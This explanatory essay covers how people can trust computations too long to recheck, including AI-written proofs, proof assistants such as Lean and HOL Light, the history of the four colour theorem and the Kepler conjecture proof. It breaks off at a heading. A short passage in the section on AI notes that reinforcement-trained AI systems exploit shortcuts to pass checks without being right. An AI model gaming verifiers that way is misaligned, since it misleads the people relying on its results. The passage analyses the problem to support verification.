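# Trusting AI-produced results in computations too large for humans to recheck

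## What it takes to trust a computation nobody can recheck

Some results in mathematics and physics rest on computations too long for any person to follow. An early example is the four colour theorem, a statement about colouring maps that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a computer search through more cases than anyone could check by hand. Physicists predict the magnetism of the electron from thousands of integrals that only computers can evaluate. AI systems now produce such results too. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives its length as 17 million lines of code.

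A reader who spent one minute on each of those lines and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 140 years. Other people still have to decide whether to rely on the theorem. No researcher can personally verify every result, a limit that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a "trust bottleneck", and mathematicians have always used theorems that they trusted someone else to have read carefully. A very long computation may have no such reader, not even its author, so confidence in it has to come from other kinds of checking.

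### Rereading, rerunning, redoing, testing

Rechecking a result means doing further work, after the result is announced, that would probably turn out differently if the result were wrong. People use the word for at least four activities, which differ in how much effort they take and which mistakes they can expose.

Rereading the steps, as a referee does with a journal article, can leave the checker understanding why the result holds. The other activities mostly do not provide that understanding, but rereading is the first to become impossible as computations grow. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, assume that a mathematician can check 1,000 elementary steps of inference an hour, which is generous. The fully written-out proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, contains hundreds of millions of such steps, and every hundred million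 would take that mathematician fifty working years. Rereading is also less reliable than its reputation suggests, even for short work. In the studies that Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) draw on in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, reviewers missed most of the errors that experimenters had planted and agreed with one another only weakly.

Rerunning the program means giving the same code the same input, preferably on a different machine, and comparing the outputs. A match shows that the code exists, runs, and produces the announced output. It shows little about whether the code is right, since a program with a mistake will usually repeat it. Rerunning can still be hard. After Claude wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at it. Buzzard reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean*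 (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, that his own computer quickly ran out of memory. The code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Independent recalculation means reaching the same result again with different people, a different method or different code. In August 2026, three months before the full proof, Anthropic reported that Claude had proved a partial result: more than 66% of the points that the Riemann hypothesis concerns lie where all of them would lie if the hypothesis were true. The previous best was about 42%. Gusev and Bernal Neira record that an independent proof by a different method later gave the same bounds. A mistake in one argument is unlikely to reappear in an argument built another way. Recalculation often takes nearly as much work as the original, and agreement is strong evidence only if the two efforts are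 truly independent. Two groups who copy the same wrong formula from a textbook will agree because of a shared error.

People can test an answer without knowing how it was found. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the answer. The factors serve as a certificate, meaning extra data that comes with an answer and makes checking it much easier than finding it. Most answers come with nothing so decisive, so people fall back on consistency conditions, which are properties that any correct answer must have.

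One can check 4,729 × 3,187 = 15,071,323 by repeatedly adding up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. The factors reduce to 4 and 1, and the product reduces to 4. Since 4 × 1 = 4, the product passes. The incorrect answer 15,071,423 reduces to 5, so it fails. But 15,017,323, which has two digits swapped, also reduces to 4 and passes.

### Where an error can enter

Which recheck is worth doing depends on where the mistake might be. A computed result can go wrong in any of these places:

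- The question as specified. Someone has to translate the question people care about into a form that a machine can work on, and the translation may mean something else. A definition that counts zero as a natural number, where the theorem's readers start at one, is enough.
- The method. The argument that reduces the problem to a computation may skip a case, or an approximation may drop a term that matters. A wrong sign in a derivation belongs here too. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 and withdrew three of them over a sign error.
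- The code. The method may be sound while the program does something different.
- The hardware, along with the compiler and operating system that sit between it and the program. Yu and Jia give the example of the 1994 Pentium processor, whose circuits got some divisions wrong.
- The report of what was computed. Some 290 of the OpenAI results came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In around 38 of these, according to Xena, the main theorem of the paper appears nowhere in the code, which sometimes proves only an intermediate result. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who learns that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it.

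Programs that check for mistakes can contain mistakes too. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of AI agents to work on research topics in optimisation and physical science, but gave them no scientific ideas. In one project, the agents built a program that computed lower bounds for optimisation problems, meaning values that no solution can go below, and produced a certificate with each bound for a separate checker to verify. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. It did not enforce some of the conditions for a step to be valid, and some of its supposedly exact arithmetic was off by up to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

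After the repair, 188 of the 269 old bounds still passed, and a fresh run certified 203. Nobody showed any of the bounds to be false, but the agents had lost the justification for 81 of the old ones. Rerunning the faulty checker on the same records would still have passed all 269.

Each validation method covers only part of the list above. A rerun on another machine can expose a hardware fault or a misreported number, but not a wrong formula. Independently written code exposes bugs, but two programs that start from the same misstated question will agree on the answer to it. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms a factorization of 8,051 regardless of any errors in the search that produced it, but it doesn't show that 8,051 was the right number to factor.

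### Standards for computer proofs, and proof assistants

Before AI systems arrived, mathematicians had developed some standards for large computer-assisted proofs, which were controversial at first because nobody could practicably check them by hand. Klowden and Tao (2026) describe these standards in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. Authors publish replicable code so that others can run it. They confine the computation to specific, clearly stated lemmas, separate from the conceptual part of the paper. They also supply related data and "checksums" so that others can compare the output with what they already know, much as digit sums can help check a product.

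When a paper isolates its computation, a mathematician can read the human part in the traditional way while assuming one precise statement, such as that every item on a certain list has a certain property. A programmer who knows nothing about the rest of the paper can write new code to test that statement. Klowden and Tao think these habits moved mathematics towards the natural sciences, where a well-designed and well-reported experiment is an acceptable source of truth alongside theory. The standards make checking possible but do not guarantee that anyone does it, so a bug in published code can go unnoticed.

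A proof assistant replaces the special-purpose program with a general one. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or HOL Light, a person or an AI system writes a proof as code, and the software checks each step against the rules of logic. A proof written out fully enough to be checked this way is called a formal proof. Most of the software only helps the author find and arrange the steps. Users don't need to trust that part, because only a small program inside it, the kernel, determines whether the finished proof is accepted. Leonardo de Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, adds that users can export a proof and check it outside the software that produced it.

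When a formal proof covers the whole argument, checking it will expose any skipped case or wrong sign. The remaining risk is an error in the kernel, the machine it runs on, or the wording of the theorem. Gusev and Bernal Neira rank a formal proof as the strongest kind of mechanical check, but note that no such check can settle whether someone proved the right thing.

### The calculations in particle physics

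Physicists have no proof-checking kernel for most of their large calculations. These calculations produce a number with an uncertainty, and the number usually depends on approximations that a physicist must justify separately.

Many of these computations use Feynman diagrams, drawings in which lines stand for particles and the points where lines meet stand for their interactions. Fixed rules turn each diagram into an integral, and the prediction is the sum of the integrals for all the diagrams that fit the process. Lines in a diagram can close into loops, and the number of loops, called the loop order, measures how far someone has carried the approximation. For electrons and light, contributions generally shrink quickly from one loop order to the next, so a few orders give great precision, but higher orders take much more work. Calculating the electron's magnetism takes one diagram at one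 loop and 12,672 at five.

The electron and its heavier relative, the muon, behave as tiny magnets. Physicists express the strength of each magnet as a number, g, which is exactly 2 in the simplest theory, Dirac's equation of 1928. Diagrams with loops add small corrections, and the anomalous magnetic moment, a = (g − 2)/2, measures the resulting shift. The one-loop diagram contributes α/2π, about 0.00116, where α ≈ 1/137 measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Later work refines that figure. Experimenters can measure the anomalous magnetic moment to many digits, so a small error in one diagram among thousands could look like a disagreement between theory and experiment.

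Counting loops fails for the strong nuclear force at low energies because the contributions do not shrink as loops are added. Physicists instead use lattice QCD, which replaces the continuous space and time of quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of that force, with a grid of points. A computer generates many random samples of the fields on the grid, in the proportions the theory sets, and averages over them to obtain quantities such as the mass of the proton or the strong force's share of the muon's anomalous magnetic moment.

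The average has statistical noise, and the grid's spacing and limited size distort the result. Research groups therefore repeat the calculation on finer and larger grids and extrapolate. They publish the result with an error budget, which lists every known source of uncertainty and its size but leaves out mistakes that nobody thought of.

### What changes when an AI system does the work

Computations too long for people to read used to be rare, and people had often spent years on each. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 human work-years and came to some 500,000 lines. Claude wrote its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, Anthropic reports. That is more than a million lines a day, compared with 25,000 per work-year for the Kepler proof. Line counts overstate the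 AI's output, though. Hales mentions another AI-written proof, on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. But even if nine in ten of Claude's lines were padding, a day's output would match more than four work-years on the Kepler proof.

AI agents can produce results faster than people can review them. In a few weeks, agents run by Gusev and Bernal Neira produced material for 45 potential papers and 8 experimental programmes. One person would need about 160 working days to review it all at three days each, which the two researchers consider short. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, which is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about the rest. AI reviewers can do some of the work, and agents found every error the researchers know of in this project, but a reviewer can miss the same errors as the agent whose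 work it reviews.

AI also weakens older signals of quality. An author who spent months producing a result could hardly avoid understanding it, so a signature meant that at least one person had been through the work. Someone who typed a prompt may not have done that. Mathematicians also judge an argument by what Klowden and Tao call its "smell", an impression of soundness that experts form before they check any step. AI systems learn to produce text that resembles correct proofs, so this impression is weak evidence that a proof is correct. The blunders that Klowden and Tao describe, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime, are a poor guide to the strongest current models, but polished writing is no better as evidence when mistakes are rare and subtle.

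When nobody can recheck a computation, checks that don't depend on who produced it become more valuable. Terence Tao argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that once a machine has verified a formal proof, its correctness no longer depends on how careful or well regarded its author is.

Even these checks may be less reliable if a developer has optimised the producer to pass them. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, rewards outputs that score well on some test, and an output can score well without being right. Reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut", according to de Moura's slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, which is why de Moura treats a sound kernel as a matter of AI safety. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tao, quoted in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities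 requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), warns that AI tools in mathematics are particularly vulnerable to this, partly because of the financial incentives of the companies that make them. A check that catches nine in ten of the slips human authors make by accident may catch far fewer errors when training rewards whatever gets past it.

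## How the four colour theorem came to be accepted

Appel and Haken proved the four colour theorem at the University of Illinois in 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point may share a colour. Although Appel and Haken were trying to avoid mistakes, not to get past a checker, other mathematicians took almost thirty years to settle their doubts about the proof.

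### A case that works by hand

Mathematicians usually turn the map into a graph by putting a dot (a vertex) in each country and drawing a line (an edge) between two dots whenever their countries share a border. The task is to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Extra edges only make this harder, so it is enough to prove the theorem for triangulations, graphs in which every region between the edges is a triangle. The degree of a vertex is its number of neighbours.

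If the theorem were false, some triangulations would need five colours. One with the fewest vertices is a minimal counterexample, and four colours would be enough for any smaller planar graph. The proof aims to show that no minimal counterexample exists.

A minimal counterexample cannot contain a vertex v with at most three neighbours. Deleting v would leave a smaller graph, which could be four-coloured because the counterexample is minimal. The neighbours of v would use at most three colours, leaving at least one for v, so the whole graph could be four-coloured and would not be a counterexample.

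A vertex v with four neighbours takes more work. With v deleted, the rest can be coloured as before. If the neighbours use only three colours, v takes the fourth. Otherwise, suppose the north neighbour is red, the east blue, the south green and the west yellow. The vertices that can be reached from the north neighbour by stepping only on red and green vertices form a set called a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green in this chain leaves a valid colouring, because every vertex next to the chain is blue or yellow.

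If the red-green chain that starts at the north neighbour misses the south neighbour, swapping red and green in that chain turns north green, so v can be red. If the chain includes the south neighbour, the swap is useless, but there is a red-green path from north to south. Together with v, this path forms a closed loop that separates the east neighbour from the west neighbour. A blue-yellow path from east to west would have to cross the loop, which is impossible because edges do not cross. Swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the east neighbour therefore turns east yellow and leaves west yellow, so v can be blue.

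Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published this argument in 1879, along with a similar one for a vertex with five neighbours. That case needed two swaps, and Kempe made both at once, but one swap can alter the chain that the other relies on. The supposed proof stood until Percy Heawood pointed out this flaw in 1890.

### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

If Kempe had been right about degree five, the proof would have been complete, because every triangulation has a vertex of degree five or less. Euler's formula implies that a triangulation with V vertices has exactly 3V − 6 edges. Each edge has two ends, so the degrees add up to 6V − 12. If each vertex is given a "charge" of 6 minus its degree, the charges add up to 12, so some vertex must have positive charge and therefore degree five or less.

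In a minimal counterexample, only vertices of degree five have positive charge, +1 each. The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch had the idea of moving charge between vertices to find out what else the counterexample must contain. In a 1977 *Scientific American* article, Appel and Haken explain this with a simple rule in which every vertex of degree five gives 1/5 of a unit to each neighbour of degree seven or more.

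Suppose that no vertex of degree five is next to another vertex of degree five or to one of degree six. Each vertex of degree five then gives away its whole charge and ends at 0. Vertices of degree six stay at 0. A vertex of degree seven starts at −1 and needs at least six neighbours of degree five to become positive, but its seven neighbours form a ring, so two of those six would be adjacent. A vertex of degree eight starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, so it stays negative, as do vertices of higher degree. No vertex ends up positive, which contradicts the total charge still being 12.

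So every triangulation whose vertices all have degree five or more contains a 5–5 pair or a 5–6 pair. Mathematicians call such a list of patterns, or configurations, an unavoidable set. Paul Wernicke found this one in 1904. It does not prove the theorem, because nobody can rule out either pair in a minimal counterexample. A configuration is reducible if one can show that no minimal counterexample contains it, as in the case of four neighbours above. An unavoidable set made entirely of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, because a minimal counterexample would have to contain one of them, which is impossible.

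Larger configurations are sometimes reducible where small ones are not. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four vertices of degree five, surrounded by a ring of six others, is reducible. Wilson (2016) recounts in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* that the ring can be coloured in essentially 31 ways. Sixteen of them extend directly to the diamond, and Kempe swaps turn the other 15 into colourings that do. With each vertex added to the ring, the number of colourings roughly triples, reaching 199,291 for a ring of 14, and the computer time grew about fourfold.

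A computer can do this in rounds. It first marks the ring colourings that extend directly. In each later round, it marks those that some swap is certain to turn into an already marked one, stopping when all are marked or a round adds nothing. If all are marked, the configuration is reducible. If some remain unmarked, the configuration may still be reducible by a stronger method, but a searcher can discard it and look for another, because only the acceptances have to be right.

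### The 1976 proof

A much shorter proof had seemed possible in 1971. Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the whole theorem would follow if one particular configuration passed this test. Heesch recognised it from his list of configurations that had passed. Shimamoto asked for a recheck anyway, and after 26 hours the computer showed that the configuration failed.

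Appel and Haken's proof did not depend on any single configuration. They first programmed the discharging too, but in late 1975 they dropped that program and moved the charges by hand, which made it easier to change the rules as they went. They ended with 487 rules and analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, while their computers spent 1,200 hours testing more than 2,000 configurations. Their first preprint listed 1,936 configurations, which they cut to 1,482 for publication by removing repeats and any configuration that contained a smaller one on the list. They estimated that a person would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

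Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month going through the 700 pages of handwork and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typos, and she corrected all but fifty herself. The remaining ones took five days to repair, which Haken saw as evidence of an "incredible stability". He had a point, because if a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he and Appel could usually replace it with others nearby. But replacing configurations only helps with mistakes in individual cases, and a mistake in the definition of reducibility would have affected all 1,482.

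Frank Allaire, a rival who had expected to finish a proof within months, refereed the reducibility half of the proof, which the referees checked with an independent program. Jean Mayer refereed the discharging half, and Appel spent much of a sabbatical in Montpellier going through it with Mayer step by step. This second check was careful but not independent, because Appel took part in checking his own proof.

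When Haken presented the proof in Toronto in August 1976, many mathematicians in the audience suspected that the computer printouts contained an error. The errors later found were in the part done by humans. In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student who was checking the discharging argument, found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct. One configuration also contained a drawing error. Rumours grew that the proof had failed, and Appel and Haken answered them in a 1986 article. Their 1989 book corrected all the known errors and printed the 450 pages of supporting detail that had previously been available only on microfiche. Wilson reports no other significant error.

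### Redoing the proof instead of checking it

Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas, four specialists in graph theory, tried to read the 1976 proof in 1993 and gave up after about a week. They explain why in their 1997 paper, *The Four-Colour Theorem*. To check reducibility, they would have had to write their own programs and type in descriptions of some 1,400 graphs. They doubted the discharging most. It was extremely complicated, and as far as they knew nobody had independently checked all of it. They decided it would be easier, and more fun, to make a new proof with the same general strategy, and doing so took them a year.

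Their proof has 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. A reader can follow the argument on paper for vertices of degree five, six, and twelve or more. For degrees seven to eleven, they wrote about 13,000 lines of proof in a fixed format. A person could check any one line, and a computer can check all of them in about 20 minutes. Checking reducibility took another three hours on a workstation of the time.

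They also chose a longer computation to keep the human part simpler. Using all the reduction methods they knew, they could get the set down to 591 configurations. But one method needed a delicate safety check by hand, which they judged "too dangerous and complicated", so they left that method out and kept the larger set.

Robertson and colleagues put their programs and data online. Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the referees, wrote separate programs in a different language and ran them on two kinds of processor. His results matched the originals on both reducibility and unavoidability. Another student independently checked the unavoidability scripts. The computer part could be recalculated independently because Robertson and colleagues had stated exactly what the computer was supposed to establish.

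Readers see the 633 configurations as drawings in an appendix, while the programs read them from a file. If the two differed, the facts checked by hand and those checked by computer would apply to different sets of configurations. Robertson and colleagues avoided this problem by having the programs repeat the hand check on the file.

### Gonthier's formal proof

Readers of the 1997 proof still had to trust its programs or write their own. In *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had already argued that a more convincing proof needed more use of computers. He proposed aiming for a single run of a program, with a proof that the program outputs yes only if the theorem is true. A proof checker could then check that proof.

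In 2000, Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, began by formally proving that part of the 1997 code was correct. But such a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification might be wrong. *Formal Proof* describes formalising the whole theorem as the only solution. Each specification then becomes an intermediate step, and if it is wrong in a way that matters, the proof of the next step will fail. Gonthier finished formalising the theorem in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq.

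The computation is part of the formal proof. Gonthier first proved that any configuration that passes a certain test is reducible. Coq then ran the test on all 633 configurations, including 137 with a ring of 14, each of which involves about 20 million cases. Nobody has to trust the test program, because the formal proof also shows that the program is correct.

Gonthier's formal proof also covers steps that earlier proofs had left to human readers. Robertson and colleagues had omitted the proof of a "folklore" theorem about how a configuration and its ring sit inside a larger graph, calling it straightforward but lengthy. Gonthier proved the step that relied on it. He also wrote new scripts for degrees five and six, which Robertson and colleagues had handled by hand in 1997, and proved the passage from maps in the plane to finite combinatorial objects, even for maps with infinitely wiggly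 borders. Formalising reducibility, which involved the heavy computation, took a few part-time months. The underlying graph theory took a few years, although mathematicians normally explain it with pictures.

A sceptical reader mainly has to check the statement of the theorem. It rests on about 40 lines defining maps and borders and about 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers, out of some 60,000 lines in all. The reader also has to trust Coq. But as Toft and Jensen point out in *Problem 2.1*, nobody made Coq for this one theorem. It is used on many other proofs, so people have more chances to notice a fault.

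### Was it a proof?

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians could accept the theorem only by changing what they meant by "proof". A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and see that it is right, which gives them good reason to believe that someone could write it out in full formal detail. No one has gone through the reducibility part of the four colour proof. People believe that a complete argument exists because a computer produced a certain output and computers are generally reliable, which is empirical evidence, like the result of an experiment.

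Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem. He compared trusting the computer to a community's trust in Simon, a mathematical genius who stops giving proofs and simply announces results. If "Simon says" is not a proof, however good Simon's record, it is hard to see why "the computer says" should be one. There are better grounds for trusting the computer, since people know how it works, but both are appeals to a reliable source.

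Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability concerns how people check a proof, not what a proof is. Mathematicians want to survey an argument so that they can tell whether it is a proof. If a computer gives them another way to tell, the concept of proof has not changed. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in the same year that relying on experience was not new, since anyone who does a long calculation in a proof, or uses someone else's, trusts that the person or machine did it correctly. Edward Swart, who had worked on the problem with Allaire, said that "Computers do not get tired" (quoted by Wilson), and thought human checking was weakest in long case analyses, where people get tired and their attention wanders.

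Teller's distinction seems right, but it does not resolve Tymoczko's practical worry. If the computer's output is evidence that a proof exists, people still have to ask how good the evidence is. Detlefsen and Luker show that the difference is one of degree, but the degree matters because a reader can redo a page of arithmetic, while in 1977 few people could find another 1,200 hours of computer time. Gonthier's work greatly reduced how much a person needs to survey, though it did not make the whole argument surveyable.

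In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis criticised the idea of proving software correct, but their argument also applies to the four colour proof. They observed that published proofs often contain mistakes, so a proof alone does not make mathematicians confident in a theorem. Confidence grows as people read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it, and use the theorem in other work, where a false result tends to cause noticeable problems. A machine-made verification is long and dull. Nobody will read it for interest or discuss it with colleagues, so it never goes through the process that makes ordinary theorems reliable.

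The experience of Robertson and colleagues supports this, since all four were experts with good reason to read the 1976 proof and could not bring themselves to do it. But the social process also left Kempe's error in place for eleven years, in a proof short enough for anyone to read. The process can also be less thorough than De Millo, Lipton and Perlis suggest. Klowden and Tao write that referees do not always check long papers line by line, except for the most important results. Lipton recalls in a blog post, *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), that Haken soon came to Yale to present the proof to a full room, but a talk cannot cover 10,000 neighbourhoods.

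The 1979 paper underrated people's ability to examine and reuse programs as well as arguments. Fijavž's rewritten code was part of a social process, and so is the everyday use of Coq. In this case, examining and reusing programs worked better than reading arguments. Kempe's error, most of the 800 mistakes and the one that Schmidt found were all in work done by hand, while two independent sets of programs confirmed the computer part. Mathematicians became more willing to accept the theorem as later authors used machines for more of the argument and left less of it unchecked. Wilson writes that after Gonthier's check, even the doubters could consider the theorem proved.

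Some critics had never worried about errors. William Thurston, a leading geometer, thought that the controversy had little to do with doubt about the theorem and reflected a desire to understand why it was true. Ian Stewart complained that the existence of a reducible unavoidable set looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Formal checking doesn't address that complaint, but a recent proof may help. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of places where a large triangulation can be reduced grows in proportion to its size. If such places turn up almost everywhere, it is less surprising that there is always at least one.

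The proof by Inoue and colleagues uses 8,202 configurations, and the computer must handle more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, which it sorts into groups. The checks take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores. There is no formal proof. They say one would require a proof system with an accepted formal account of C++, which they needed for speed. Instead, readers are meant to check the algorithms as mathematics and then confirm that the published code matches them. They also had Google's Gemini check the code, but note that this does not guarantee correctness.

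## Formal proof and the Kepler conjecture

By the time Gonthier formalised the four colour theorem, other mathematicians had already simplified its proof. Thomas Hales, an American mathematician, turned to proof assistants because the referees had worked for years on his proof of the Kepler conjecture and given up.

In a 1611 booklet on snowflakes, the astronomer Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Mathematicians call this arrangement the face-centred cubic packing. The balls fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%, and some other packings reach the same density.

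### Hales's 1998 proof

Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. A packing contains infinitely many balls, so they had to reduce the problem to a finite one. For discs in the plane, it is enough to give each disc the region closer to its centre than to any other disc's centre, and to show that no region is too small. Hales (2024) explains in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* why this method fails for balls. A ball in Kepler's packing has a region with twelve diamond-shaped faces, but a different arrangement of neighbours can give one ball a smaller region, a regular dodecahedron. Regular dodecahedra cannot fill space, so other balls must have larger regions, and an argument about one region at a time does not account for this.

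Hales spent years designing a better way to divide space. With his division, any counterexample must contain a ball with an unusually tight cluster of neighbours. He represented each cluster as a planar graph, with a vertex for each neighbouring ball and edges between balls that are close together. He worked out a long list of conditions that the graph of a counterexample must satisfy, and called the graphs that satisfy them "tame". A computer search produced a list of just over 5,000 graphs that included every tame one.

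The remaining task was to show that none of these graphs could come from a real counterexample. The distances and angles in a cluster obey complicated nonlinear conditions, so Hales replaced them with weaker linear ones. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the idea with the conditions x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. If x² is replaced by a new variable y, and the only fact kept about y is that y ≥ 4, then x + y has to be at most 3 and at least 6. This is impossible, so the original conditions are impossible too.

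A linear program is a problem with linear conditions like these, usually with a quantity to maximise or minimise. Computers can solve large ones quickly. If the weakened conditions still had a solution, Hales split the case into smaller ones and tried again. The proof used about 100,000 linear programs.

### Interval arithmetic

The proof also relied on about a thousand nonlinear inequalities. Each typically states that, at every point in some range, at least one of a few formulas is negative. Many have six variables, one for each edge of a tetrahedron. Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges of numbers at once, because evaluating a formula at even a million points would not rule out an exception between them.

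Suppose we want to prove that x(1 − x) < 0.6 for every x from 0 to 1. Both x and 1 − x lie in [0, 1], so their product lies in [0, 1], but this bound is too loose to prove the claim. If x is in [0, 0.5], then 1 − x is in [0.5, 1] and the product is in [0, 0.5]. If x is in [0.5, 1], the ranges are swapped and the product is again in [0, 0.5]. These two cases prove the claim for all infinitely many values of x.

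The product never exceeds 0.25. Interval arithmetic overestimates it by treating x and 1 − x as if they varied independently, and cutting the range into smaller pieces reduces the overestimate. This takes much more computation with six variables, since halving every range turns one box into 64. Hales and Ferguson needed fewer boxes because they also used the derivatives of each formula. For x − arctan x between 1 and 2, plain interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.11 to 1.22, which doesn't show whether the expression is positive or negative. With derivatives, Hales and colleagues get a range from 0.108 to 0.927.

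Computers round numbers, so a program must round the ends of each range outwards to keep the true value inside it. The 1998 programs did this by changing a processor setting that affects all later arithmetic. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) reports that the code changes this setting in at least 400 places. A misplaced change could make a range slightly too narrow, and the program might then accept a false inequality without warning. Hales and Ferguson wrote separate programs, in C++ and C, and checked them against each other for bugs.

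### The referees

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, invited Hales to submit the proof. Its editors hoped to build confidence in computer-assisted proofs by verifying this one completely, according to *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004). Twelve referees began work in 1999 on 250 pages of argument and more than 3 gigabytes of code and data. They stopped four years later, and Robert MacPherson, one of the editors, said the effort had failed. Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the referees, reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct but that the referees could not certify it.

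The referees had run a long seminar on the proof and checked many individual claims, some of which took weeks. Every claim they checked was correct. But they could not check everything, and Hales wrote in *Formal Proof* (2008) that, as far as he knew, they never examined the computer code carefully. The inequalities also had little internal structure, so confirming some of them gave limited reason to trust the rest. The 99% figure was an expert's judgement about the whole proof, and nobody could measure it.

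The *Annals of Mathematics* published the theoretical part in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006. The *Annals* also changed its policy. According to its *Editorial Board* page, referees check the human part of a computer-assisted proof in the traditional way, but the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line". Instead, they look at how the authors guarded against mistakes, for example by using interval arithmetic to control rounding or by repeating calculations in case of a machine fault.

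Twelve expert referees checked the proof for years but missed a gap in the human part. Hales and his collaborators found it later, while rewriting the proof in more detail. The original argument assumed, without complete justification, that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons. The repair takes up about 13 pages of the 2009 paper, but the theorem held, so Fejes Tóth's confidence in it was justified.

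### How a small kernel can check a huge proof

In January 2003, Hales announced a project to produce a formal proof. He called it Flyspeck, after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". Most of the project used John Harrison's proof assistant HOL Light, whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long.

The kernel has ten rules of inference and three axioms. One of the rules takes the theorems a = b and b = c and returns the theorem a = c. One axiom provides an infinite collection of objects. Another makes two functions equal if they give the same output for every input. The third, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an object with a given property whenever one exists. Users build the rest of mathematics from these rules and axioms, including the meanings of "and" and "not".

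HOL Light uses the type system of its programming language to prevent anyone from bypassing the rules. Programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text, and can reject code that mixes them up. HOL Light has a type for theorems, and only the kernel can create values of that type. Code outside the kernel can search for a proof by any method, including guessing or consulting another program. A bug in that code may stop it from finding a proof, but it cannot produce a false theorem unless the kernel or the software beneath it is faulty.

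Finding a proof is fundamentally harder than checking one, and the kernel only has to check proofs. Harrison (2008) explains in *Formal Proof—Theory and Practice* that a program can check any proposed formal proof in standard logic, but no program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this second point in the 1930s.

Lean takes a somewhat different approach, in which the code outside the kernel constructs a complete proof as a piece of data and hands it over for checking. In Lean, a statement is itself a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Here is a small theorem with its proof:

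```
theorem swap_parts (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states the theorem that, for any statements p and q, a proof h of "p and q" can be turned into a proof of "q and p". The second line is the proof, which uses `And.intro` to combine proofs of two statements into a proof that both are true.

The kernel computes the type of each piece. Since h is a proof of "p and q", `h.right` is a proof of q and `h.left` is a proof of p. Combining them in that order gives a proof of "q and p", which matches the first line, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the order were reversed, the result would be a proof of "p and q", and Lean would reject it.

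The author could also have replaced the second line with `by tauto`, a Mathlib command that searches for proofs of simple logical facts. It would produce a similar object, which the kernel would check in the same way. Most mathematics in Lean relies on at most three axioms beyond the kernel's built-in rules: a version of the axiom of choice, an axiom that treats logically equivalent statements as equal, and one for grouping equivalent objects together. A user can ask Lean to list the axioms behind any theorem, which would reveal any extra axiom that somebody had slipped in.

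People still have to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, and the Flyspeck team tried to make this easy by counting balls instead of defining density. In their formal statement, the balls have radius 1, and the number of ball centres inside a large sphere of radius r is at most πr³/√18 plus a constant times r². The r² term allows for effects at the boundary and matters less as r grows.

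### Flyspeck

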